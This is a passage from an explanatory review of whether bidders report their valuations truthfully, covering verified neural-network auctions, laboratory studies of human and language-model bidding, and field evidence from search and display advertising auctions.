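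If the solver finds a violation, Guo and colleagues train the network again, either from a fresh start or with a penalty on the violations found. As a last resort, they raise the winner's price to the point above which every bid of hers would win, and leave the item unsold if she bid less than that.

They tested the method on 65 distributions, including ones based on eBay sales, Ethereum block auctions and a US electricity market, and compared revenue with an upper limit that no truthful auction need reach. The table shows the average shortfall on the randomly generated distributions, together with seven hand-made ones in the two-bidder case:

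| Auction | Two bidders | Three bidders | Five bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified network | 0.26% | 0.36% | 0.87% |
| RegretNet, with truthfulness enforced | 2.7% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Second-price auction with the best reserve | 4.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% |

With five bidders, the enforced version of RegretNet earned less than a second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve. Guo and colleagues conclude that violations inflate the original RegretNet's revenue. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the enforced version, because they gave it the same training budget as their own, much smaller network and say it may need more.

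Unlike RegretNet, the verified network also requires the seller to know the joint distribution of valuations, not just have a sample from it, and the networks must stay small enough for the solver. Checking each of the larger RegretNet versions for five bidders took 21 to 100 minutes. So far the method covers only a single item, or identical items for bidders who want one each. It does not cover auctions with ten different items, where RegretFormer's large hidden regret appeared.

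## Controlled experiments: do people and language models bid their values?

Bidders may misreport their valuations even when a search finds no profitable lie in an auction rule. To check, a researcher has to compare each bid with the bidder's valuation, which only the bidder knows in a real auction. Laboratory experiments solve this by assigning the valuations. For example, an experimenter sells a fictitious item and tells one subject that it is worth $40 to her. If she wins it for $31, she receives the $9 difference in cash. If she bids $50, the experimenter knows she has overbid.

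Economists call these assigned amounts induced values. Using them makes the experiment meet the assumptions of the second-price proof, because a subject's valuation doesn't depend on what anyone else knows, and if she wins, she earns her valuation minus the price. If she still misreports, she either has misjudged her own interest or wants something other than the money.

### The same auction as a sealed bid and as a rising price

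Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, compared the sealed-bid second-price auction with an ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. In theory the two are equivalent, because a sealed bid acts as a dropout price chosen in advance, and the price in both should equal the second-highest valuation.

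Valuations in the experiment were affiliated, meaning that a high valuation for one subject made high valuations for the others more likely. This doesn't change the best bid, since each subject knew exactly what the item was worth to her.

According to Li, each subject was randomly assigned to either ascending or sealed-bid auctions and played 30 in a row, with a new valuation each time. The price equalled the second-highest valuation in 76% of the ascending auctions and at most 20% of the sealed-bid auctions. Subjects in the ascending auctions learned to bid truthfully after a few rounds, while sealed-bid prices stayed above the price that truthful bidding predicts throughout.

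Later experiments found the same pattern at different rates. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran first-, second- and third-price auctions with five and ten bidders. Li in 2017, and Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch in 2022, compared the sealed bid with an ascending clock, a displayed price that rises in small steps. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, collected the rates, some of them rounded, to compare people with language models:

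| Experiment | Format | Bid at valuation | Bid above valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagel and Levin, five bidders | Sealed second-price | 27% | 67% |
| Li, 2017 | Sealed second-price | 50% | 40% |
| Li, 2017 | Ascending clock | 67% | 18% |
| Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch | Sealed second-price | 44% | 40% |
| Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch | Ascending clock | 83% | 12% |

The typical overbid is modest. In the two later experiments, the average bid was 8% and 10% above the valuation in the sealed-bid auctions, compared with 2% and 1% in the clock auctions. The clock figures are less complete because the auction stops before the winner reveals the most she would have paid.

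### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li argues that people do much better in one of the two equivalent formats because it is easier to see there that honesty is best, a difference the usual definition of truthfulness ignores. He calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at any point where a bidder might first abandon it, the most she could get by doing so is no more than the least she could get by sticking to it. An auction is obviously strategy-proof if truthful bidding is obviously dominant.

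A bidder who values the item at $40 decides whether to stay or quit at each price in the ascending auction, but makes only one decision in the sealed-bid auction.

| Situation | Worst result of the truthful choice | Best result of departing from it | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock at $30, truthful choice is to stay | Someone outlasts her: $0 | Quit now: $0 | Yes |
| Clock at $41, truthful choice is to quit | $0 | Stay, and someone outlasts her: $0 | Yes |
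| Sealed bid, truthful choice is $40 | Loses: $0 | Bid $50 and win against bids of zero: $40 | No |

The $40 gain in the last row doesn't justify bidding $50, because a bid of $40 would have earned the same gain. To see this, a subject has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids, as the second-price proof does. A subject who skips that step sees only that a higher bid wins more often and that the price is someone else's bid.

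Every obviously strategy-proof auction is also truthful in the ordinary sense, and no group of bidders can all gain by departing from honesty together. If the first member of the group to depart ended up strictly better off, then some outcome of departing would be better for her than some outcome of being honest, which the definition rules out.

Li reports that the ascending auction is the only obviously strategy-proof design among single-item auctions that always sell to the bidder with the highest valuation and charge only the winner. It also requires little trust in the designer's calculations. A bidder can see that honesty is best from a description of the questions she may face and the results of her answers, even if the description leaves out how rivals' moves affect the outcome. This helped when the US Federal Communications Commission bought broadcast rights from television stations,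 since few sellers could have checked its software.

An experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, which introduced the features of the ascending auction one at a time, raises a difficulty for this explanation. According to *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), subjects bid better when they saw a rising clock and when they learned that rivals had dropped out, but letting them decide step by step whether to stay made no significant further difference. The step-by-step decision is what makes the auction obviously strategy-proof. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch also found that subjects bid truthfully more often when the instructions described a sealed-bid auction as a clock. Li's definition correctly picks out the easier format, but part of the benefit seems to come from how the auction is presented.

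### Better descriptions

If presentation matters, a clearer explanation of the rule might be enough to get people to bid their values. In 2023, Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas tested an explanation based on the idea behind the menu test. In their description, the other bids set a price for the bidder, and her own bid decides only whether she buys at that price.

The new description had no reliable effect. In Shah and colleagues' data, 37% of bids matched the valuation under the usual description and 34% under the new one. Bids were too high 41% of the time under the usual description and 43% under the new one, and the average error was $0.51 and $0.55 respectively. In a later experiment on school matching, Gonczarowski and others found that a similar description significantly improved subjects' measured understanding but changed their behaviour only modestly. Clock wording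 may work better because it suggests a procedure, "stay until the price reaches your value", that a subject can follow without understanding the argument for it.

### Distrust of the seller

A subject may understand the rule but doubt that the seller will follow it. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the winner doesn't see the runner-up's bid, so the seller can invent a higher one and charge her up to her full bid. A bidder who expects this should bid below her valuation, as in a first-price auction. Distrust could therefore lower bids, although most experiments find overbidding.

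Dianat and Freer (2023), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, tested how bidding changes when the seller can break the second-price rule. Each auction had two buyers with valuations between 0 and 100 tokens, and a third subject played the seller and kept the revenue. The groups changed at random in each of ten rounds, so sellers could not build a reputation. In one version, software applied the second-price rule. In another, the stated rule was the same, but the seller saw the bids, chose the winner and could set any price up to the winner's bid. A third version was a first-price auction.

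| Version | Predicted bid, as a share of valuation | Estimated bid |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price, rule guaranteed | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Second-price, seller sets the price | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| First-price | 0.50 | 0.74 |

In theory, the last two versions are the same auction, because a seller who can charge the full bid without detection will do so. Sellers often overcharged but typically stopped short of the full bid, and buyers bid as if they expected a price between the two bids. Dianat and Freer then ran a version with no announced rule. Buyers and sellers both moved closer to first-price behaviour, which supports the explanation that many sellers dislike breaking a stated rule.

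For an auction designer, the drop from 1.01 to 0.83 matters more than the gap between theory and behaviour. Uncertainty about the seller cut bids by almost a fifth, even though truthful bidding was optimal under the announced rule.

Distrust doesn't explain the overbidding, however. When the software guaranteed the rule, 39% of bids were still above the valuation, 42% were below it, and only 18% equalled it. Only 28% were within one token of it. The estimated slope of 1.01 looks almost perfectly truthful only because overbids and underbids roughly cancelled out.

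### Experience and stakes

Practice helps slowly at best. In the 1987 experiment, thirty rounds were not enough to bring bids into line with values. In Dianat and Freer's guaranteed version, the estimated slope was about 1.10 over the last five rounds, further from the truthful slope of 1 than the 1.01 for all ten rounds.

One reason is that overbidding rarely costs anything. Suppose a subject values an item at $50, bids $55 and faces one rival whose bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The extra $5 matters only if the rival bids between $50 and $55. This happens 5% of the time and loses her $2.50 on average, so her expected loss is 12.5 cents, compared with an expected gain of $12.50 from bidding $50. In this setup, overbidding by a fraction e reduces her expected profit by a fraction e², so a 10% overbid costs her 1%. Over 30 such rounds, she would lose money from overbidding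 only once or twice on average.

In an ascending auction, she would see the mistake in time to correct it, because the displayed price would be above her valuation. Levin and colleagues similarly attribute the difference between the formats to the information each gives bidders during play.

Small losses can't fully explain overbidding. With four rivals instead of one, the same 10% overbid costs a bidder about 12% of their profit, yet two-thirds of the bids in Kagel and Levin's five-bidder auctions were too high. If the size of the loss alone determined how people bid, overbidding should be rarer with five bidders than with two.

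High stakes do not guarantee honesty either. Li reviews evidence from the clearinghouse that matches US medical graduates to hospital jobs. For practical purposes, applicants do best to rank the jobs in their true order, and the clearinghouse prominently advises them to do so, but 17% of those surveyed said they had not. When researchers paid medical students who had recently used the clearinghouse to play the same algorithm as an experiment, 23% submitted untruthful rankings. In Hungary and Israel, some students ranked a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. These people were ranking options rather than bidding, but like bidders they had to recognise that a truthful report could not hurt them.

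### What overbidding does to welfare, revenue and estimates

If every bidder overbids by 10%, the highest valuation still wins, the price is 10% higher, and a designer who reads the bids as valuations overestimates each valuation by 10%. Welfare falls only when some bidders overbid more than others. Suppose Ana bids her true $100 for the painting and Ben, who values it at $80, bids $104. Ben wins, pays $100 and loses $20. Welfare falls from $100 to $80, while revenue rises from $80 to $100. A designer who relied on the bids would calculate welfare as $104 and think the outcome was optimal.

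In Kagel and Levin's experiment, the bidder with the highest valuation won 79% of the second-price auctions and 82% of the first-price auctions. The second-price format, where people should bid their valuations, was therefore no better at selecting the right winner than the first-price format, where they should bid less. The second-price auctions probably lost much less than 21% of the possible welfare, because a modest overbid beats only a rival with a slightly higher valuation.

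The second-price format has a clearer advantage when a designer needs the valuations themselves. Buyers in Dianat and Freer's first-price auctions bid about 74% of their valuations, while theory predicted 50%. A designer who assumed equilibrium behaviour would double each bid and infer a valuation of 118 for a buyer whose true valuation was 80. In the guaranteed second-price auction, she could have used the average bid as an estimate of the average valuation and been off by about 1%, although she would still have misjudged individual buyers' valuations.

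Errors of the size seen in sealed second-price auctions may reduce revenue only slightly when a designer uses the bids to set a reserve. Suppose two bidders have valuations spread evenly between $0 and $100, and both overbid by 10%. Their bids then look like valuations spread between $0 and $110, so the designer computes a reserve of $55 instead of $50. If she uses it in an ascending auction where people bid truthfully, she earns $41.40 on average instead of $41.67. Her revenue forecast is further off, at $45.83. A seller who mistook shaded first-price bids for valuations lost half of the revenue a reserve could add.

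A seller who cares only about revenue may not want bidders to understand the auction. Li cites a theoretical argument by two other economists, Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak, that a designer might profit from rules that confuse unsophisticated participants. For example, overbidding in sealed second-price auctions can raise the seller's revenue, at least until bidders notice their losses or stay away.

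Some comparisons between auction designs hold even when people overbid. In *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry*, Ke, Kubitz and Liu (2026) studied sales in which bidders must pay to learn their full valuations, as a company does when it examines a takeover target. Each potential bidder saw a partial signal of their valuation and decided whether to enter. Those who entered paid a fee, learned their valuations and took part in a sealed second-price auction. In one version, anyone could enter. In another, the seller capped the number of entrants and chose them at random. In a third, bidders first reported their level of interest without obligation, and the seller admitted those who reported the most interest.

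Bidders overbid on average in every version, but this did not materially affect the comparison between versions. Larger departures from theory came before the auction. With a high entry cost, having bidders state interest first raised more revenue than either alternative, although theory predicted that it would only match the random cap. More people took part than the model predicted. With a low entry cost, the advantage of having bidders state interest first shrank because the process admitted the bidders with the highest valuations less reliably than predicted. A model that assumes truthful bids can therefore be wrong mainly about who bids.

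### Language models in the laboratory

Researchers have begun to run the same experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some want a cheap substitute for human subjects, and others want to know how software agents will bid on people's behalf.

The September 2026 version of Shah and colleagues' paper compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3 8B with human data in seven settings. Three copies of a model bid against one another. Each receives the rules, a valuation (or, in two settings, a noisy estimate of it) and an instruction to maximise expected profit. The GPT-4o experiments, with more than 5,000 bidders, cost less than $400, while a comparable human study costs about $15,000.

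Shah and colleagues measure the average distance between a bid and the theoretically best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. A dash in the table means the model produced eight or fewer usable bids.

| Setting | Humans | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5 mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, same value for everyone | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
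| Second-price, same value for everyone | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, affiliated private values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock, dropouts hidden | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, independent private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Clock, dropouts shown | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

Auction settings rank in a similar order of difficulty for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash as for humans. The five private-value settings form ten pairs, and in eight of them the setting that is harder for humans is also harder for GPT-4o. The same is true for Claude and Gemini in five of the six pairs with enough data. All three models bid worse in first-price than in second-price auctions, and a clock reduces their errors wherever the data allow a comparison.

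Language models' bidding errors differ from people's in size and direction. In second-price auctions with independent valuations, about 92% of untruthful human bids are too high. Shah and colleagues found that, among bids more than 2% away from the valuation, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low, while about two-thirds of Claude's were too high. An auction designer who used GPT-4o to forecast revenue from human bidders would expect prices below the second-highest valuation, but the human experiments suggest prices above it.

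The other two models are poor stand-ins for people. GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly with private values, so it made too few errors to compare with people's. In the clock auctions it stated the best strategy and never completed the step-by-step procedure. It still made large errors when the item was worth the same to everyone but each bidder had only a noisy estimate of that value. In that setting, bidders have to account for the winner usually being the one with the most optimistic estimate. Llama 3 8B made large errors in every setting, and when the sealed-bid private-value settings are ordered by error size, its order is the reverse of people's.

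The human column deserves some caution because Shah and colleagues reconstructed it from published summaries, as individual bids were rarely available. Their first-price figure of 24.8% is based on human bids close to the full valuation. With five bidders, the best bid is four-fifths of the valuation, so people who bid their full valuation would score 25% but never make a profit. The conclusion that first-price auctions are harder for people doesn't depend on this figure alone, as Dianat and Freer's buyers also missed the first-price prediction by a wide margin.

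#### Simpler interfaces for models

Zhu and colleagues asked whether a clock also helps models that bid for their users. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, with three bidders and valuations from $0 to $49. The clock didn't reveal when rivals left, so it gave bidders no extra information about one another. All four models bid closer to their valuations on average:

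| Model | Average bid minus valuation, sealed | Average bid minus valuation, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

They then kept the sealed bid and added text to the instructions. Averaged over the four models, the distance between bid and valuation changed as follows:

| Added or changed text | Without it | With it |
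|---|---|---|
| Spells out what happens if the bidder wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| States that the bid decides whether she wins, not what she pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Asks her to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Describes the rule as a price set by the other bids | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Asks her to predict what rivals will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells her that she is risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

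The first two changes helped, but after a correction for the 20 different texts tried, both effects fall just short of the usual 5% significance level. Asking the models to think about rivals, which would make sense in a first-price auction, made their bids worse.

Each model wrote a short plan before bidding, and these plans help explain the errors. The most common plan was to bid just below the valuation to keep a profit margin, which suits a first-price auction but not the auction the models were in. When a plan named a dollar amount, the bid almost always matched it. The models bid more truthfully after reading that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price. However, the researchers' keyword search found this point in none of the 600 plans, though it may have missed other wordings. An auction operator therefore can't tell from a model's account of the rules whether it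 bids truthfully.

#### Truthful bids from one model and not another

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a much smaller test with two of Meta's models. Three bidders had valuations such as $40, $65 and $90, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equalled the valuation in 30 of 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B's did in 1 of 30, and its winning bids ranged from $75 to $100.

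Both models gave the item to the right bidder every time. This is little evidence of their honesty, because a bidder who values the item at $90 beats rivals at $40 and $65 with any bid above $65. An operator who checked only the allocations would have rated the two models equally. The difference between them would matter if the valuations were closer together, or if the operator used the bids to set a reserve.

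#### Stronger models and unfamiliar wording

More capable models come much closer to truthful bidding under the standard rules. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids were on average within 3 cents of the valuation. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these three studies.

Models that bid almost exactly their valuations under one description of an auction did not always do so under another. When Zhu and colleagues tried to make honesty look safe by describing the price in the same auction as set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. In 145 of its plans, mostly under this wording, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction with three bidders, two-thirds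 of the valuation, and then bid that amount in a second-price auction. A designer who wants to take a model's bids as valuations would need to test that model on the exact instructions the auction will use.

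## Field data: bidding and revenue in advertising markets

A bid of 50 cents in a search engine's records doesn't show whether the advertiser values a click at 50 cents or at a dollar.

Researchers can test whether advertisers bid truthfully in two ways. They can study how bids and prices change when a platform changes its auction rule, since truthful bidders and those who shade their bids should respond differently. Or they can assume a model of bidding, use it to infer valuations from bids, and test a prediction that follows. In both cases, the conclusion about truthfulness is only as reliable as the assumptions about how advertisers behave.

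### Overture's bid cycles

Overture, a seller of search ads that later became part of Yahoo!, generally charged advertisers their own bids for each click between June 2002 and June 2003. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, so they could learn by trial and error how far below their valuations to bid.

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, explain why such bids never settle. Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another, and both want the top slot. If the first bids 60 cents, the second bids 61. The first advertiser can no longer win the top slot profitably, so she drops to the minimum bid of 5 cents and keeps the second slot for less. The second advertiser then drops to 6 cents. They outbid each other a penny at a time until the second advertiser reaches 61 cents, and the cycle begins again.

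Some advertisers left this work to software. They entered the most they would pay for a click, and the program raised the bid a cent at a time to get the best available position and lowered it whenever a lower bid would keep the same position. When two such programs competed, their bids formed a sawtooth pattern of gradual climbs and sudden drops. Ostrovsky and Edelman found this pattern for most keywords and most periods in Overture's data.

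A single bid in such a record is weak evidence of an advertiser's valuation. In the example, the second advertiser bids between 6 and 61 cents and never comes near 80. Ostrovsky and Edelman therefore used each advertiser's highest bid in a week to estimate her valuation. If advertisers never bid more than a click is worth to them, this estimate may be too low but not too high. A longer period would catch more of the peaks, but valuations might change during it.

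They then calculated what a VCG auction would have earned on Overture's 1,000 top keywords if every advertiser had bid her estimated valuation. They had no data on individual clicks, so they assumed that clicks fall off from slot to slot at the same rate for every keyword, with the second slot getting 77.7% as many as the first and the tenth 7.8%.

VCG would have earned 66% of Overture's actual revenue on the average keyword, and 107% on keywords with an average of at least ten bidders. Ostrovsky and Edelman consider the second group more relevant, because the number of bidders on valuable keywords was growing. They also note that both figures are lower bounds, because they are based on lower-bound estimates of valuations.

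The example with two advertisers suggests why the number of bidders matters. With a single slot, bids that climb steadily from 5 to 60 cents earn the seller about 33 cents per click on average, while a second-price auction earns 60. With two slots, both advertisers get one. If their bids climb together, the seller earns about 58 cents from both slots for every click on the top one. By the same measure, VCG with a 5-cent minimum price would earn about 21 cents, because it charges the top advertiser mainly for the few extra clicks she takes from her rival. Stopping the bidding cycles raises revenue only when enough advertisers also compete for the lower slots.

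The 107% figure is a prediction for a VCG auction that Overture never held. It assumes that advertisers who were used to outbidding one another by a penny would have bid their valuations once the auction rule made that optimal. Ostrovsky and Edelman acknowledge that a repeated VCG auction may have other equilibria, and they chose truthful bidding as the most straightforward one.

Edelman and Ostrovsky also checked whether the cycles had ended by 2005, when Google and Yahoo! had both adopted rules based on the second-price auction. They couldn't see the bids, so they recorded the top-ranked ad for ten search phrases about every seven minutes for almost two weeks. The median time before the top ad changed was 14 minutes on each search engine. Valuations probably don't change that often, so they concluded that advertisers were still reacting to one another's bids. Without the bids, they couldn't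 rule out a technical cause for the changes.

### The switch to first-price display auctions

Display ads are the banners and boxes on web pages. When someone opens a page, an ad exchange auctions each space in a fraction of a second, and firms called demand-side platforms bid on behalf of advertisers. Until 2019 most exchanges used second-price auctions. Several exchanges, including Google's, the largest, then moved to first-price auctions. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, one reason was that publishers had begun collecting first-price bids from several exchanges at once, which complicated bidding in a final second-price auction. Advertisers also suspected sellers of manipulating the minimum prices.

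Suppose one advertiser values a thousand views at $10 and another at $6, and both bid honestly in a second-price auction. The price is $6. If the exchange switches to a first-price auction and neither advertiser changes her bid, the price rises to $10. Once the first advertiser learns to bid just above $6, the price falls back to about $6. If she had bid that way from the first day of the switch, the price would hardly have moved.

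*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) studies publishers on the Xandr exchange that switched to first-price auctions in four groups at different dates. At each date, the publishers that had not switched served as a comparison, so a seasonal rise in advertising prices would affect both groups. Revenue per ad sold immediately rose by 35% to 75% after the switch.

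After the later switches, part of the increase faded, which is consistent with bidders learning to shade their bids. The evidence is weaker under synthetic control, a method that compares the publishers that switched with a weighted mix of others chosen to match their earlier prices. By that method, the increase after the last switch is not statistically significant.

The jump in prices implies that many advertisers were still using bids suited to the second-price rule, and it shows that the winners' old bids were well above the prices they had been paying. It doesn't prove that the old bids equalled valuations. If both advertisers in the example had bid 80% of their valuations, the price would have risen by the same percentage, from $4.80 to $8.

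#### Did bids fall enough?

Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, studied individual bids on another platform, which switched in early 2019 and asked not to be named. They followed 19 million bids for 11 long-running ads, placed by four large bidding platforms on one publisher's website, from a month before the switch to three months after. The bidder and placement for each ad stayed the same throughout.

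After the switch, bids fell by about 5% on average, but the price paid for these ads rose by about 35% and stayed there. A lower bid can still be too high, so Alcobendas and Zeithammer estimated how much each bidder would have to value the space to justify her bid.

Suppose a bidder offers 50 cents per thousand views and wins 20% of the time, and competing bids show that an offer of 40 cents would have won 15% of the time. Let x be her valuation. If she prefers her own bid to the lower one, then

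0.20 · (x − 50) ≥ 0.15 · (x − 40),

which means that x is at least 80 cents. Repeating this for every lower bid and keeping the largest answer gives a lower bound on her valuation. The method doesn't assume that the market has reached an equilibrium or that bidders are alike. It does assume that each bidder knows how her chances of winning change with her bid.

Alcobendas and Zeithammer compared this bound with the average bid for the same ad before the switch, which they took as the valuation because the old auction was second-price. The bound was about 30% higher on average, with no downward trend over three months. For 8 of the 11 ads, the bidder hadn't shaded its bids enough.

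The 30% figure depends on the assumption that bidders had rejected every lower bid, including the best one. Under the weaker assumption that they preferred their bids to a lower bid picked at random, the median ad's bound was 6% to 15% above its old bid. The ads are also atypical, since most ads run for less time and many bidders are smaller.

These results complicate the explanation that prices fell back because bidders learned to shade. On the publisher's whole website, prices and revenue returned to their old levels about five weeks after the switch, but the bidders in the sample still hadn't adjusted after three months. To explain the fall in average prices, Alcobendas and Zeithammer suggest that bidders may have shaded only on new ads, that other bidders may have cut their bids too far, or that some advertisers may have moved their spending to other publishers.

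The finding also depends on the old bids being honest. If bidders had already been bidding 77% of their valuations under the second-price rule, a bound 30% above the old bids would be no higher than their true valuations, and the apparent mistake would disappear. Honest bidding is the best choice in a single second-price auction, but demand-side platforms work within clients' budgets and return targets, which can hold bids below valuations. The exchange must also have charged the true second price, and how Google's exchange ran its auctions became an issue in court.

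For a platform choosing between the two rules, bidders' slow adjustment is the more useful result. In 2019 Google tested first-price auctions for several months on 10% of the inventory in its Ad Manager system. Alcobendas and Zeithammer argue that such a test greatly overstates long-run revenue from first-price auctions, because bidders haven't had time to adjust.

### Yahoo!'s reserve prices

Ostrovsky and Schwarz describe an experiment at Yahoo! that tested Myerson's reserve formula in a real market. By 2008, Yahoo! sold search ads through GSP auctions with a minimum price of 10 cents per click on every keyword, a figure it had reached by trial and error after starting at 1 cent in 1998. The experiment covered 461,648 keywords and set a separate reserve for each.

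The formula needs the distribution of valuations, but GSP bids are not valuations. In the earlier GSP example, advertisers who value a click at $4, $2 and $1 may bid $1.70, $1.44 and $1. Using GSP bids in place of valuations would have produced reserves that were too low.

The researchers first had to estimate advertisers' valuations from their bids, using a model of equilibrium bidding. For each keyword, they recorded the average number of advertisers and the average and spread of their bids, leaving out the highest bid because the model doesn't determine it. They then simulated auctions with valuations drawn from a lognormal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are very large. They computed the equilibrium bids for these valuations and adjusted the distribution until the simulated auctions matched the recorded figures.

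The median estimated optimal reserve was 20 cents, twice the old reserve. The estimate was 9 cents or less for a tenth of keywords and 72 cents or more for another tenth.

These estimates assume that advertisers had settled on the equilibrium with the lowest prices. In the GSP example, the same three advertisers could also have settled on bids of $3.60, $2.89 and $2. The estimated valuations would then have been $10, $4 and $2, at least twice the true ones, and the reserve would have been about twice as high as it should have been.

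Yahoo! guarded against errors by moving each reserve only about halfway from 10 cents to the estimated optimum. Simulations suggested that this would sacrifice little. For a keyword with six bidders and an optimal reserve of 37 cents, the midpoint captured about 70% of the possible gain. Setting a reserve too high can lose much more revenue than setting it too low by the same amount, so a seller who is unsure of the optimum should aim low. Ostrovsky and Schwarz think this may help explain why earlier studies had found reserves in many real auctions to be well below the theoretical optimum.

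#### What happened to revenue

The company randomly assigned 95% of the keywords to the new reserves and kept the other 5% at 10 cents. The researchers compared a month in May and June 2008 with a month in August, after all the new reserves had taken effect. The new reserves removed almost one ad per page on average.

Measuring revenue was harder because searches for many keywords rose or fell sharply over the summer. Searches related to Mother's Day fell, for instance, while those related to the Olympics rose. A simple comparison showed a 13% gain in revenue, but removing a single keyword from the control group cut it to about 8%. In their December 2009 working paper, Ostrovsky and Schwarz held the number of searches per keyword constant and estimated a gain of 2.7%. The 2023 journal version replaced that estimate but still reports that revenue increased substantially.

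The working paper also divided the keywords into groups. Its figures are better evidence of where reserves helped than of how much they helped:

| Keywords | Estimated effect on revenue |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | −2.2% |
| At least 10 searches a day | +3.3% |
| Estimated optimal reserve below 20 cents | −9.2% |
| Estimated optimal reserve of 20 cents or more | +3.8% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | about +10% |
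| At least 5.5 advertisers on average | about +2.5% |

Auction theory predicts the last contrast, since a reserve matters most when few advertisers compete. The losses occurred where the model was too crude. Yahoo! lowered the reserve for ads that users were more likely to click. If a keyword's reserve rose from 10 to 12 cents, the advertisers with the most attractive ads might therefore face a reserve below 10 cents and pay less than before. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that advertisers may not bother to optimise their bids on rarely searched keywords, or that the estimates for those keywords were less accurate.

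The overall revenue gain supports the whole procedure, including the formula, the bidding model and the halfway rule. It is much weaker evidence for any single valuation estimate. Revenue changes little near the best reserve, so estimates that were somewhat wrong could have produced much the same gain. Yahoo! moved reserves 40% of the way to the estimated optimum for some keywords and 50% or 60% for others, and the researchers found no systematic difference in revenue between them.

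The experiment also didn't test whether advertisers shade their bids once they know that those bids will determine later reserves. Ostrovsky and Schwarz ignored this incentive, partly because one advertiser has little influence on the reserve for a keyword with many bidders. The company wanted a common reserve for everyone bidding on a keyword, adjusted only for ad quality, so they didn't base each advertiser's reserve solely on other advertisers' bids.

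### Reserves when advertisers need to reach enough people

A later experiment with display ads tested reserve prices and also gave a direct sign that bids were not simply valuations. Choi and Mela (2018), in *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, report that advertisers raised their bids when a publisher raised its reserve prices. A bidder in a second-price auction who cares only about valuation minus price has no reason to do this, because a higher reserve may price her out but doesn't change what an ad is worth to her.

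Choi and Mela explain the increase with a minimum-impression constraint, meaning that an advertiser must show her ad a certain number of times to reach enough people. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 blocks of ad space, and an advertiser's valuations for them are spread evenly between $0 and $10. She has no rivals, but she needs at least 400 blocks. At a reserve of $5, honest bids win her 500 blocks, which is enough. At a reserve of $7, honest bids would win only 300, so she adds $1 to every bid and wins the 400 blocks that she values at $6 or more. She loses money on the blocks she values below $7 but gains on the campaign as a whole.

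A publisher who assumes that bids are honest will choose the wrong reserve here. The publisher expects to earn $2,500 at a reserve of $5 and $2,100 at $7, and so chooses $5. But because the advertiser needs 400 blocks, the $7 reserve would earn $2,800.

The published study, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, found that reserve prices raised the publisher's revenue by 35% compared with having none. The 2018 working paper reported 32%. Accounting for the constraint when choosing the reserves raised revenue by a further nine percentage points over ignoring it. In a final field experiment testing the model's predictions, revenue tended to be highest near the reserves the model recommended.

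The 35% isn't comparable with the gains at Yahoo! because Yahoo!'s old reserve of 10 cents already provided part of the benefit. The nine points are more relevant to truthfulness because they measure what the publisher would lose by leaving one feature of the advertisers' problem out of the model.

### Four explanations for the same bid

Suppose an advertiser's valuation is $10 and she bids $6. She may be shading her bid to get a better price. Her budget may be too small to bid more on every page. Her software may still be learning what to bid, or it may apply a discount she didn't choose. Each explanation implies a different response to a new auction rule, but a platform's records usually include the $6 but not the $10 or the reason for the difference.

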